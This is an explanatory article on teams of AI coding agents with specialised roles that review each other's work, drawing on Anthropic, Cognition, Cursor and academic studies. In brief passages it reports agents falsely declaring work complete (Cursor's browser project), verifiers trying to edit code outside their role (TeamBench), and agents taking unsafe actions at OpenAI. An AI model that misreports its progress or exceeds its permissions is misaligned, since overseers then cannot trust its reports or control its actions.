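# Teams of AI agents with specialised roles that review each other's work

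## What a team of AI agents is

A team of AI agents is a group of programs that run on large language models, share one task and pass work to one another. Each agent has its own job, such as planning, writing code, testing it or looking for security holes. In many teams, the agents also check each other's work before it reaches customers or readers. Software companies have developed the idea furthest, and most of the evidence about it comes from programming.

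### The basic terms

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in its engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system*. An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any function that the software around the model lets it call, such as searching the web, opening a file, running a program or sending an email. The model itself only produces text. To open a file, for example, it writes a request, and the software opens the file and adds the contents to the model's input. The model then reads them and picks the next step. The loop ends when the model judges the task finished or reaches a limit that its builders set, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, emphasises reading the results of each step. An agent that runs its own code and sees the error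 message has evidence about whether the last step worked.

A model's context is everything it can take into account at one moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the results of its tools. Context has a limited length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's research system cut off text beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory before reaching the limit. Two agents on the same model share no knowledge of a task unless something passes it from one to the other.

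An agent's role is its job in the team. Its instructions, its tools, its permissions, the information it sees and the model it runs on set that role. A coder and a security reviewer may use the same model and still differ a great deal, because the reviewer sees only the finished change and has no permission to edit it.

The orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. It may be an agent itself or an ordinary program that runs the same steps in the same order every time. Anthropic calls the fixed version a workflow and uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process. A handoff is the transfer of work and information from one agent to another. The receiving agent starts with what the handoff contains, so a requirement left out of it may never be recovered.

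### How a change gets into a product

A company keeps its website's code in a shared store called a repository. To change something, a programmer or an agent edits a copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the changes into the shared code, which shows every added and deleted line. Opening it starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on every proposed change. Reviewers read the change and leave comments. Once the tests pass and the reviewers agree, somebody merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the shared code. Deployment is a separate step that puts the merged code on the servers customers use. Some companies deploy automatically after every merge, so merging is the last decision before a change reaches customers.

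Problems usually arise between opening a proposed change and merging it. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) lists the everyday cases: CI fails, a reviewer sends back six comments, or someone else's merge creates a conflict. On the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an agent commonly does this follow-up work.

### One request and six agents

Suppose a small company runs a website where customers log in with a password. Those who forget it have to write to the support desk. The owner tells the company's team of six AI agents to add a password reset to the site and announce it to customers.

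| Role | Receives | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (the orchestrator) | The owner's request and a view of the existing code | A written specification and a task for each worker |
| Coder | The specification and a copy of the repository | A pull request |
| Tester | The specification, the pull request and a private test copy of the site | A pass, or a list of failures with the steps that cause them |
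| Security reviewer | The specification and the pull request, without the coder's working history | An approval, or a list of weaknesses |
| Content writer | The specification and screenshots from the test copy | A help page and an announcement email |
| Release agent | The approved pull request and the approved text | The live feature and the published announcement |

The owner's sentence leaves nearly everything open, so the planner has to write down the details that every later agent will work from. A customer will type in an email address and receive a link that works once and expires after thirty minutes. The site will show the same message whether or not the address belongs to a customer, so that a stranger can't use the form to find out who has an account.

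The coder writes the feature and opens a pull request, and the existing tests pass in CI. The tester requests a password reset link, sets a new password and logs in, then tries another link after thirty-one minutes and confirms that it has expired. The security reviewer reads the code and notices a fault that the tester did not check for. A link still works after the customer has used it, so anyone who gets hold of the email before the thirty minutes are up can take over the account. The pull request goes back to the coder, which fixes the fault, and the tester adds a check that a link cannot be used twice. The content writer has drafted an email that mentions the thirty-minute limit. If the planner later shortens the limit to fifteen minutes, the email will be wrong unless someone tells the writer.

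So far every mistake has stayed inside the team's workspace, and the company could discard the whole job without a customer noticing. The release agent then takes two external actions, meaning actions with effects outside that workspace. It first **deploys the feature**, which changes a site that people rely on and starts sending links to real inboxes. It then **publishes the announcement**, which makes a claim about the feature to every customer. The announcement has to come second because it would otherwise send people to a page that does not exist. If the feature is faulty, the company can restore the earlier version of the site, but this does not recover accounts that a thief has already taken over. The company also cannot recall an email that customers have read.

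The company is invented, but its pipeline is similar to ones in use. *How we built a software factory that builds itself* (Webster, 2026) describes a system at CircleCI, a CI services firm, that turns a request into a pull request ready to merge.

### Why use more than one agent

One agent could do all six jobs in turn, and for many tasks it should. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic advises looking for the simplest solution and adding complexity only when the task needs it, since extra model calls take time and cost money. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*, Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues (2026) sorted the motives for building teams found in 114 academic and industry publications into nine categories. Three reasons explain most of the designs that companies describe in detail.

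The most obvious benefit of a team is speed. Anthropic asked its research system to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The lead agent divided the task among workers that searched at the same time, and the team found the answers, while a single agent searching step by step did not. Less of the work on the password reset can be done at the same time. The content writer can draft while the coder works, but the tester has nothing to test until there is code. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does.

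Each additional agent also has its own context. A worker can read fifty pages and return half a page, and only the half page enters the orchestrator's context. *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), an essay from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes this in the Claude Code of the time. Its helper agents usually just answered questions, and their searching stayed out of the main agent's history. This helps well before the context is full, because models tend to make poorer decisions as their context grows, an effect developers call context rot.

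The remaining reason is that an agent that did not do the work can check it. In *Multi-Agents*, a follow-up to that essay, Yan (2026) reports that Cognition's reviewing agent did best when it shared no context with the coding agent beforehand. Yan offers two explanations. A reviewer that starts with only the change has to work out what the code is for, so it may question something the coder accepted on instruction, such as a user's request for an insecure design. The reviewer also works from a short context, whereas the coder's may include hours of opened files and failed attempts. However, a reviewer that has not seen the user's instructions can object to things the user asked for, and the coder must then sort the useful comments from the rest.

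One objection is that agents running on the same model may overlook the same things. Yan answers that any shared bias comes from the model's training, which "nowadays we can assume is quite high-quality". That assumption needs to be checked by measurement.

### From role-play to regular use

The first well-known teams were simulated software companies. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one built on ChatGPT-3.5, in which agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester worked through design, coding and testing phases. At each step, two agents talked, one giving instructions and the other answering with text or code, until the code stopped changing or they had completed ten rounds. Because the model's context was short, each phase passed on only its solution, without the conversation that produced it. The finished programs averaged about 144 lines.

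Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, distrusted chat between agents, so they had their agents exchange documents in set formats. They compared chat to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. A product manager wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into lists of files and interfaces, a project manager handed out the tasks, an engineer wrote the code, and a quality engineer wrote tests for it. The engineer also ran the code and could try up to three times to fix it. The resulting programs averaged about 251 lines.

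Each paper reports that its own system did better than the other. Hong and colleagues scored programs for seven tasks from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), and gave MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues, using their own collection of task descriptions, found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Neither ranking deserves much trust, because each group used its own tests. Both papers found that roles helped. When Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from the agents' instructions, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%. Hong and colleagues found that a human had to make 10 corrections when an engineer agent worked alone and 2.5 when four roles worked together, though they tried this on only two tasks. Qian and colleagues thought the technique was better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications.

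Two years later, builders were still arguing over whether to use teams at all. Yan's essay of 12 June 2025 advised against them and recommended a single agent with one continuous context. In its example, an orchestrator divides the job of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird between two workers. One misreads its task and paints a Super Mario-style background. The other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine their work. Sending both workers the full request helps only in part, because every action involves small, unwritten decisions about style and behaviour, and two agents that cannot see each other's work will make them differently.

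The next day Anthropic published an account of its research system, arguing for teams. It persuaded at least one prominent doubter, the developer and blogger Willison (2025), who wrote, "I'm sold on multi-agent LLM systems now." The two companies disagreed less than the timing suggests, because Yan objected to agents that build parts of one product at the same time, while Anthropic's workers only searched and read. Anthropic also called most coding a poor fit for teams at that stage.

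Models improved quickly after that. In January 2026 the coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents as planners, workers and judges on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a week without human help. They produced a web browser that Cursor's chief executive said "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). It was buggy, incomplete and far from ready for business use. By April, Yan was describing teams that Cognition ran in production. Most of them followed the single-writer rule, under which one agent changes the product and the others research, advise or review.

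Reports of regular use come mostly from companies that sell these agents. They are good evidence that the practice is common but weaker evidence that it works well. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), from March, describes a team of reviewing agents that the company already ran on nearly all its own pull requests. The title of GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* refers to reviews by Copilot, the AI assistant on the largest host of shared code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that in October Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code, and that one pull request had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. OpenAI went further with the advertising product in ChatGPT, which its agents built without any human-written code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), a conference report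 from November, credits layers of automatic tests and isolated workspaces for this, but also reports problems at OpenAI, including sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

At this volume, people cannot read everything. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team that now looks for the least time people can spend on review without making incidents or reverted changes more frequent.

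## Dividing the work into roles

Builders can set the five parts of a role separately: its instructions, context, tools, permissions and model. Permissions limit what an agent can access with its tools. For example, a tester and a release agent might both have a tool for running commands, but only the release agent has permission to access the live site.

The easiest way to add a security reviewer to the password-reset team is to start a copy of the coder and put "You are a senior security engineer" at the top of its instructions. This copy reads the coder's whole history, has the same tools and can edit the same files. If it finds that a reset link works twice, it may report the fault or rewrite the code itself, and the release agent can release the code either way.

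Suppose the reviewer instead receives only the specification and the finished change. It can request links on the test copy of the site using two invented customer accounts, but it can't edit the code, and the change can't be merged until the reviewer approves it. The reviewer tries to break the link without having read the coder's reasons for thinking it safe, and must send any fault it finds back to the coder.

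### What a job title changes

Controlled tests have found little benefit from job titles alone. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, gave GPT-4o-mini the same data-science tasks under the titles data scientist, researcher, data analyst and engineer, and again with no title. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that measures how well a model finds the true cases without raising false ones. On one dataset, all five versions scored 37.3. On two other datasets, a step-by-step procedure written by an expert raised F1 from about 42 to at least 96 and from about 65 to above 94. An agent with the procedure and no title did almost as well as the agents that had both.

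In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions and had another model grade the answers out of five. The average score was 4.390 without a role and 4.373 with a generic expert role. Although the averages were close, answers given with the expert role scored higher for depth (3.823 against 3.638) and lower for clarity (4.716 against 4.896).

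Giving an agent an expert title can also make its work worse. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%. They also lowered coding scores by 0.65 points out of ten. However, writing improved, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. The models included Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, far smaller than those in current coding agents, and models trained on worked reasoning got better at coding under any persona, relevant or not. Describing tone and format to the content writer therefore seems more likely to help than giving the coder a grand title.

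These results seem to conflict with ChatDev's from 2023, in which far fewer programs ran without the role descriptions. ChatDev used an older model, and a role description can contain working instructions as well as a title.

### What separate permissions change

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared roles that exist only in the prompt with roles that the operating system enforces. In the enforced version, each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files. The Planner read the full requirements but could not edit or run anything. The Executor edited and ran the code but saw only a short brief and the Planner's messages. The Verifier could read the requirements and the Executor's evidence, and it gave the final verdict. In the prompt-only version, the agents shared their tools and message history.

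Across 400 valid runs on 25 tasks, the researchers found no reliable difference in how many tasks teams passed with enforced roles and with prompt-only roles. But verifiers with prompt-only roles tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times under enforcement. A verifier that has rewritten the code is approving its own work, so enforcement made the approval more meaningful.

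Separating roles also means that some information gets lost between agents. On average, only 21% of the critical terms in the Planner's messages reappeared in the Executor's tool use. The true loss is smaller, since an agent can follow a requirement without repeating its words, but the gap is large enough to make hiding the full specification from the coder a concern.

Permissions can also settle who makes a decision. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer. Without role instructions, all three agents usually solved the whole problem, but the teams' first answers were no less accurate. The reviewer's right to withhold an answer mattered more. Each submission received a verdict and a hint from an evaluator with access to the solution, and teams with cautious reviewers missed out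 on this help. With the gemma-4 model, the team corrected 19.8% of its wrong first answers when the reviewer could withhold answers, and 61.3% when the researchers kept the role instructions but submitted an answer in every round.

Few real projects have an evaluator with access to the correct answer. Automatic tests come closest, since they need few resources to run and identify specific failures. In the password-reset team, it makes sense to let the security reviewer block the release but not stop the coder from running tests.

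### The usual roles and their access

Role names vary a good deal. *Code as Agent Harness* lists the same basic job under the names coder, programmer, engineer and developer, and the boundaries between roles can be fluid, according to the 2026 survey. An agent's inputs, outputs and permissions are a better guide to its role than its name. The usual starting point for permissions is least privilege, the rule that each agent gets only the access its job needs.

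The planner turns the request into tasks for the other agents. In *AgentForge*, a bug-fixing system by Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026), each step of the plan specifies the agent, the work and, where relevant, the file to change. A planner needs to read widely but should not be able to edit code, or it may start building before it has decided what to build.

Kumar and colleagues ask the coder for the smallest possible edit, because each rewritten line could introduce a new error. A coder needs a private copy of the code and permission to run it. It should not have the passwords to the live site, or be able to merge its own changes or weaken the tests used to check its work.

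The tester should base its tests on the specification. AgentForge's tester instead writes tests from the coder's output. Some of these tests depended on details, such as function names, that the coder's change had altered. A tester may add tests, but it should not be able to fix the product or send messages to real customers.

The security reviewer should report each weakness along with the steps an attacker would take, so it needs a safe place to test those steps. It does not need write access to the code, real customer data or the keys to the live system.

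The six-agent team had no editor to compare the content writer's draft with the specification and test results and return corrections. An editor would catch an outdated time limit in an announcement. Neither the writer nor the editor should be able to publish, and neither needs the customer list to write or check an email.

The release agent has the most dangerous access, so it should have the least freedom. It should not be able to alter the approved change or text, and it should refuse any version without a recorded approval. An ordinary program can often do this job.

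Adding a role does not guarantee a better result. On 100 bug fixes with GPT-4o, Kumar and colleagues' full AgentForge team solved 42. It solved 19 without the planner, 28 without the tester, 31 without the agent that repairs failed code and 38 without the final critic. Their single-agent baseline solved 14, but it was one call with no tools, so it is weak evidence of what a good single agent could do. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Gemini-3 Flash, adding the planner raised the average score by 2.4 percentage points, but removing the verifier raised it by 5.5. AgentForge's tester ran the code, while Kim and colleagues' verifier could only read. The tasks and models also differed, but a role that brings in new evidence is easier to justify than one that gives another opinion.

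Dividing up the tools also has a drawback. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three agents share 18 tools, with one agent holding search, another version control and testing, and the third deployment. If the tools are split evenly, each agent has to ask another agent to use two-thirds of them. According to the paper, it must then work out which agent holds the tool, how to pass on the request, and how to interpret the result without having seen how the other agent got it.

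### One writer or several

In the password-reset team, only the coder changes the product. Cognition's two essays make the fullest argument for this single-writer rule. Yan begins the June 2025 essay with reliability, arguing that small errors compound over a long task, so every action should take account of the decisions already made elsewhere in the system.

Yan's first principle is to share context, including an agent's full working record and not just individual messages. A worker that receives only its own subtask has not seen the user's earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator read before splitting the job, either of which may change what the subtask means.

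The second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. Suppose two coders divide the password reset, one writing the page that issues links and the other the page that accepts them. The first coder stores a scrambled version of each link's secret code, as good practice suggests, but the second coder's page looks for the plain version. No link works, even though both coders followed the specification. Sharing their full histories would not have prevented this if they started at the same time, because neither choice was in the history yet.

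Yan concluded that builders should by default rule out designs that break either principle. For jobs too long for a single agent's context, Yan suggested using a separate model to condense the history into its main decisions, though this is hard to do well. Human engineers settle conflicts by talking, but Yan judged that agents talking to each other in 2025 were not much more reliable than a single agent working alone. Even a very narrow split caused trouble in 2024, when many coding products had a large model describe an edit and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread the description when it was slightly ambiguous.

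*The Specification Gap* (2026) compared one agent writing a piece of code with two agents writing separate parts of it, and varied whether they could see the section that sets up the shared data. Splitting the work lowered performance by 15.7 to 19.8 percentage points, and hiding the section lowered it by 11.2 to 15.3. Sharing the missing information would therefore solve only part of the problem. The agents had built-in biases about how to organise data, which probably made clashes more common than in ordinary work.

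By April 2026 Yan still opposed parallel writers but had accepted extra agents that contribute "intelligence rather than actions". Cognition's reviewer seems to break the first principle because it starts with no shared context. Starting without shared context is easier to defend for a reviewer than for a writer, since the coder can reject a reviewer's mistaken comment but a writer's mistaken edit goes into the product.

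Cognition does use several writers for larger jobs. A manager agent can split a feature that needs ten pull requests among child agents, each on its own isolated virtual machine. Yan reports that managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little information about, and wrote as if the children had the same context they did. Children also failed to pass on findings that affected the others, until Cognition worked on the problem. The single-writer rule here applies to each piece of work, and the manager has to keep the pieces consistent.

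GitHub's *How Squad runs coordinated AI agents inside your repository* argues for having several agents write at once. Squad is an open-source project that sets up AI agents as a lead, a frontend developer, a backend developer and a tester. When a user asks for a login feature, one agent writes the code while others start on the tests and documentation. They coordinate through a shared file in the repository that records decisions such as naming rules and chosen libraries. Each agent also has a written description of its job and a history of its past work. Squad can stop an agent from revising its own rejected code, so a different agent has to fix it.

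The shared file is a sensible but partial answer to Yan's objection. It would have helped the two coders if either had recorded the storage format before the other needed it, but it can't help with a choice that nobody noticed making. GitHub gives no measured comparison with a single writer. It says that agents sometimes make wrong assumptions and that the user still reviews and merges every pull request.

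The best evidence for having many agents write code comes from large demonstrations, such as Cursor's browser and a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. Yan replies that these projects have a simple, checkable measure of success, which most software lacks. Tests can check whether a compiler translates a program correctly, but no comparable test can show that two halves of a website feel like the same product.

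### Choosing a model for each role

Giving every role the strongest model is simple but expensive, and different models are good at different things. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* says that the company evaluates models on more than 100 categories of software task so that it can match them to the work. Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three small commercial models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to their three roles. Four of the results show the range:

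| Planner | Executor | Verifier | Tasks passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | 22.7% | $39.58 |
| Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | 26.7% | $20.52 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | 22.7% | $10.98 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | 18.7% | $2.09 |

The savings are more convincing than the ranking of the teams, because with 25 tasks and three repetitions a difference of four percentage points is three runs, and the order of the teams changed considerably between repetitions. The choice of executor and verifier appeared to matter more than the choice of planner.

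Builders can also train a model for its role. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes a coder and a tester trained from a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell when the two swapped roles.

Another approach is to have a cheap model do the work and call an expensive one for help. Cognition tried this in October 2025 with SWE-1.5, its own fast model, and Anthropic's stronger Sonnet 4.5. SWE-1.5 could call Sonnet 4.5, which Cognition named the "smart friend", whenever a problem looked difficult. The pair was fast and cheap, but it closed only a small part of the quality gap between the two models.

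The weaker model, SWE-1.5, had the difficult task of recognising when it needed help and deciding what to ask and what information to send. Cognition made those last two decisions easier by passing on the full context and encouraging broad questions such as "what should I do?" It also found that when a file was missing, the adviser should sometimes tell the lead model to read it and ask again, rather than guess at its contents. These measures could not help when SWE-1.5 did not ask for advice. Yan concluded that the lead model limited the quality of the work, and that SWE-1.5 was not strong enough for the job. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what Cognition wanted.

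Anthropic sells a similar arrangement and reports better results. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 percentage points on a set of programming problems when it could consult the larger Opus 4.6, and each task cost 11.9% less. Part of the saving may be because Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone. With an adviser, the smaller Haiku 4.5 improved from 19.7% to 41.2% on a test of hard web searches. It still scored well below Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less.

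Anthropic's documentation page *Advisor tool* points to the same weakness that Cognition found. The tool automatically sends the adviser the full transcript, so the lead model does not have to frame a question, but it still has to decide when to call. In Anthropic's tests, a short reminder to call the adviser raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about seven percentage points, made no measurable difference for Sonnet models and slightly lowered the pass rate for Opus models. On tasks where the lead model normally gathered more information before calling, an early reminder was associated with a drop of three to four points.

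Cognition had more success pairing Claude and GPT models of similar strength. The lead model then had less need to judge whether a problem was too hard for it, and could pass debugging, visual work or test writing to whichever model did each best. Yan reports "real gains in the trickiest scenarios" from using this pairing in production, but gives no figures.

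## Coordinating agents that work at the same time

Agents that take turns can each read what the last one finished, but agents that work at the same time may rely on a version of the project that another agent is already changing. The team needs rules for who can message whom, who decides, when one agent waits for another, how to combine the results and when to stop. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat these rules as a separate layer that a builder can change without changing the model, tools or information.

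### Four communication patterns

In the independent pattern, the agents never talk to each other. Each works on its own part of the task or attempts the whole task, and a program collects the results. In the centralised pattern, workers talk only to an orchestrator, as in Anthropic's research system. In the decentralised pattern, agents message each other directly and none is in charge. The hybrid pattern keeps the orchestrator but lets some workers talk to each other.

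An orchestrator with n workers needs n links. If every worker can talk to every other, the workers need n(n − 1)/2 links, one for each pair.

| Pattern | Who talks to whom | Links | 5 workers | 20 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centralised | Each worker with the orchestrator | n | 5 | 20 |
| Decentralised | Every worker with every other worker | n(n − 1)/2 | 10 | 190 |
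| Hybrid | Each worker with the orchestrator, and some workers with each other | More than n, up to n(n + 1)/2 | 6 to 15 | 21 to 210 |

If each end of a link sends one message per round, the number of messages is twice the number of links. Going from 5 workers to 20 therefore multiplies the orchestrator's traffic by 4 and the traffic between peers by 19. These counts don't measure which pattern gets the best results.

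Every message also takes up space in the context of the agent that reads it. In a centralised team, most of that load falls on the orchestrator. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, suggests adding a level, so that the orchestrator deals with two "feature leads" and each lead manages two or three specialists. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* instead describes named agents that coordinate on a shared message board. A board needs only one link per agent, but it doesn't reduce how much the agents have to read. If 20 agents each post an update and each reads all the others, they read 380 posts in total.

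### Task lists, claims and stopping rules

Most teams coordinate through a shared list of tasks, also called tickets. Osmani explains that in Claude Code's agent teams, each task is pending, in progress, completed or blocked, and a blocked task names the tasks it depends on. In the password-reset team, the task "test that links expire" would stay blocked until the coder finished the reset page. The task would then become pending, and a free agent could claim it by adding its name.

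Agents that claim tasks avoid duplicating each other's work. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested a tool that records agents' claims in a shared log. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and useful output more than tripled. Sarkar also built the tool, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation. The log also revealed problems that pull request history can hide, such as agents racing to close the same task.

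A shared plan lets agents check a decision before they build on it. In one of Osmani's demonstrations, an agent proposed a plan for adding a "favourites" feature, and the lead rejected it because it left out a necessary database change. Intent, an open-source system for running large teams, keeps the specification outside any single agent's context, where all of them can search and edit it. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), an account of a talk by one of Intent's builders, reports that models often stop early because they treat the job as done. Intent therefore notifies them when a finished task has unlocked new ones.

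Agents can also fail to stop. Osmani recommends a limit of eight attempts per agent, with a pause before each retry to ask what failed and whether the agent is repeating itself. Osmani also recommends that an agent pause and alert the lead when it has used 85% of its token budget, and that a fresh agent replace one that hits the same error three or more times. These limits come from practice, and Osmani gives no measurements to support them.

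### Locks and optimistic concurrency

Suppose the company adds a second coder. One coder is building the password-reset email and the other a purchase receipt, and both must add an entry to the file that lists every email the site sends. Both read version 7 of the file. The first coder saves its entry, creating version 8. The second then saves its own copy, still based on version 7, which erases the first coder's entry without either agent seeing an error.

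A lock prevents this by letting only one agent at a time change the file. The first coder takes the lock, reads version 7, saves version 8 and releases the lock. The second coder waits, then reads version 8 and saves version 9 with both entries. The drawback is that the second coder has to wait, and may wait forever if the first crashes while holding the lock.

Optimistic concurrency lets both coders read and work freely, but a write fails if the state has changed since the agent read it. When the second coder tries to save a change based on version 7, the software rejects it because the file is now at version 8. The coder reads the new version, adds its entry again and saves version 9. This works well when collisions are rare, but frequent collisions make agents spend much of their time redoing work.

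Heng (2026) points out in *Global Coherence* that language models complicate the version check. The check has to cover everything the agent read that influenced its change, not just the file it is about to write. If the planner shortens the reset link's time limit after the content writer has read it, a check that covers only the announcement email will still pass.

### Separate copies and merging

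Coding agents usually avoid overwriting each other's edits by working on separate copies of the code, so conflicts appear only when the copies are merged. Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, can combine edits to different places automatically. It reports a conflict when two changes alter the same lines, or when one deletes a file that the other has edited.

Such conflicts are common. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as others. When the researchers replayed the merging of 747 pairs, 19.8% of pairs from the same coding product conflicted, compared with 41.7% of pairs from different products. This gap suggests that different products work badly together, but it may partly reflect differences between the projects. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent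 AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories and found conflict rates of 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). *ATM* (2026) cites a larger dataset of more than 107,000 simulated merges of agents' pull requests, 27.67% of which conflicted.

Two changes can also merge cleanly but fail to work together, like the two halves of the password reset that were written for different ways of storing links. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives an example in which one agent's function returns a plain list, but another agent's code is written for a dictionary, in which each item has a label. Git accepts both changes, and the fault appears only when somebody runs the two parts together.

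Warning agents about a conflict helps only if the warning arrives before the edit. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested this in scripted scenarios with up to 32 agents rewriting one file at once. When a system detected overlaps and warned the agents, n agents still produced n − 1 conflicts, as many as with no coordination. A planner that scheduled the work to avoid overlapping edits prevented all conflicts.

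### Cursor's January 2026 experiments

Cursor ran into most of these problems while building its browser. Wilson Lin, the engineer who led the project, first asked a single agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to plan and write a browser engine. Lin recalls in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of the work and kept declaring success far too early.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes the first real team, a group of agents with equal status that coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without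 it, and more detailed instructions did not help.

Lin then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency, which was simpler and more robust, but the project still made little progress. Without a hierarchy, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser, and no agent took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

The version that worked had separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and finished it without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh.

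Lin later wrote that separating the roles took several attempts. An early version made a full plan at the start and then had to wait for its slowest worker. The next version had one lead agent plan, assign, review, merge and judge the work. That agent paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project complete when it was not. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs and went back to planners that write no code. The final design also had no judge, because by then agents were following instructions to the end reasonably well.

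Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts before changes entered the shared code. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, work piled up. Cursor removed the role and let workers resolve their own conflicts.

For the same reason, Cursor stopped requiring every commit (a saved set of changes) to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typing mistake could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor instead let small errors into the code and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. In an interview about the browser, Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin says that the error rate stayed stable. About 2,000 agents ran at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine, and most commits had no conflicts because the planners had divided the work well. One agent needed a JavaScript engine that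 others had not finished, so it used an existing one until theirs was ready.

### What outsiders found in the browser

Lin said the browser had more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Two days after the announcement, a blogger tried to build it and got 34 errors. embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, also found no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 commits, and noted that recent pull requests had been merged with failing CI. This fits badly with Lin's assurance that errors disappeared after a few commits, but it does not prove that the code never compiled, because 100 commits would take only six minutes at the swarm's peak of about 1,000 an hour. Lin later wrote that a system like this needs a separate clean version, which an agent regularly repairs before release.

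By 19 January the project had build instructions. Willison followed them and got a working browser window, as described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a post with the same title as Cursor's. Google's home page and Willison's own site were legible and mostly correct, but had obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) scored the browser's more than three million lines of code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. It estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, but the scores match what people had noticed when reading the code. Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment. Its planner agents seem to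 have been better at keeping workers' tasks separate than at giving the whole codebase a clear structure.

### The later swarms

In April Cursor and the chip maker NVIDIA applied the system to 235 small programs that run on graphics chips. Lin, Modi and colleagues report in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* that over three weeks it beat the baseline on 149 of them, with an average speed gain of 38% across all 235. A single text file contained all the coordination rules. Each program was a separate problem with a measurable speed, so the workers had far less to agree on than the browser's builders did.

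In July, Cursor ran a test that made coordination harder. It had its old and new swarms rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or the internet. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the two swarms using the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new swarm passed 73% to 85% of a hidden set of test queries, depending on the models, while the old one passed 11% to 77%. Every version of the new swarm eventually reached 100%.

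The old and new swarms differed most clearly in their merge conflicts. With the model Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in two hours and had more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents edited the most contested file, which had 7,771 conflicts. The worst file in the new run had 47 conflicts. The old swarm also built three separate packages for the database's query language, because planners with no information about each other had designed the same part.

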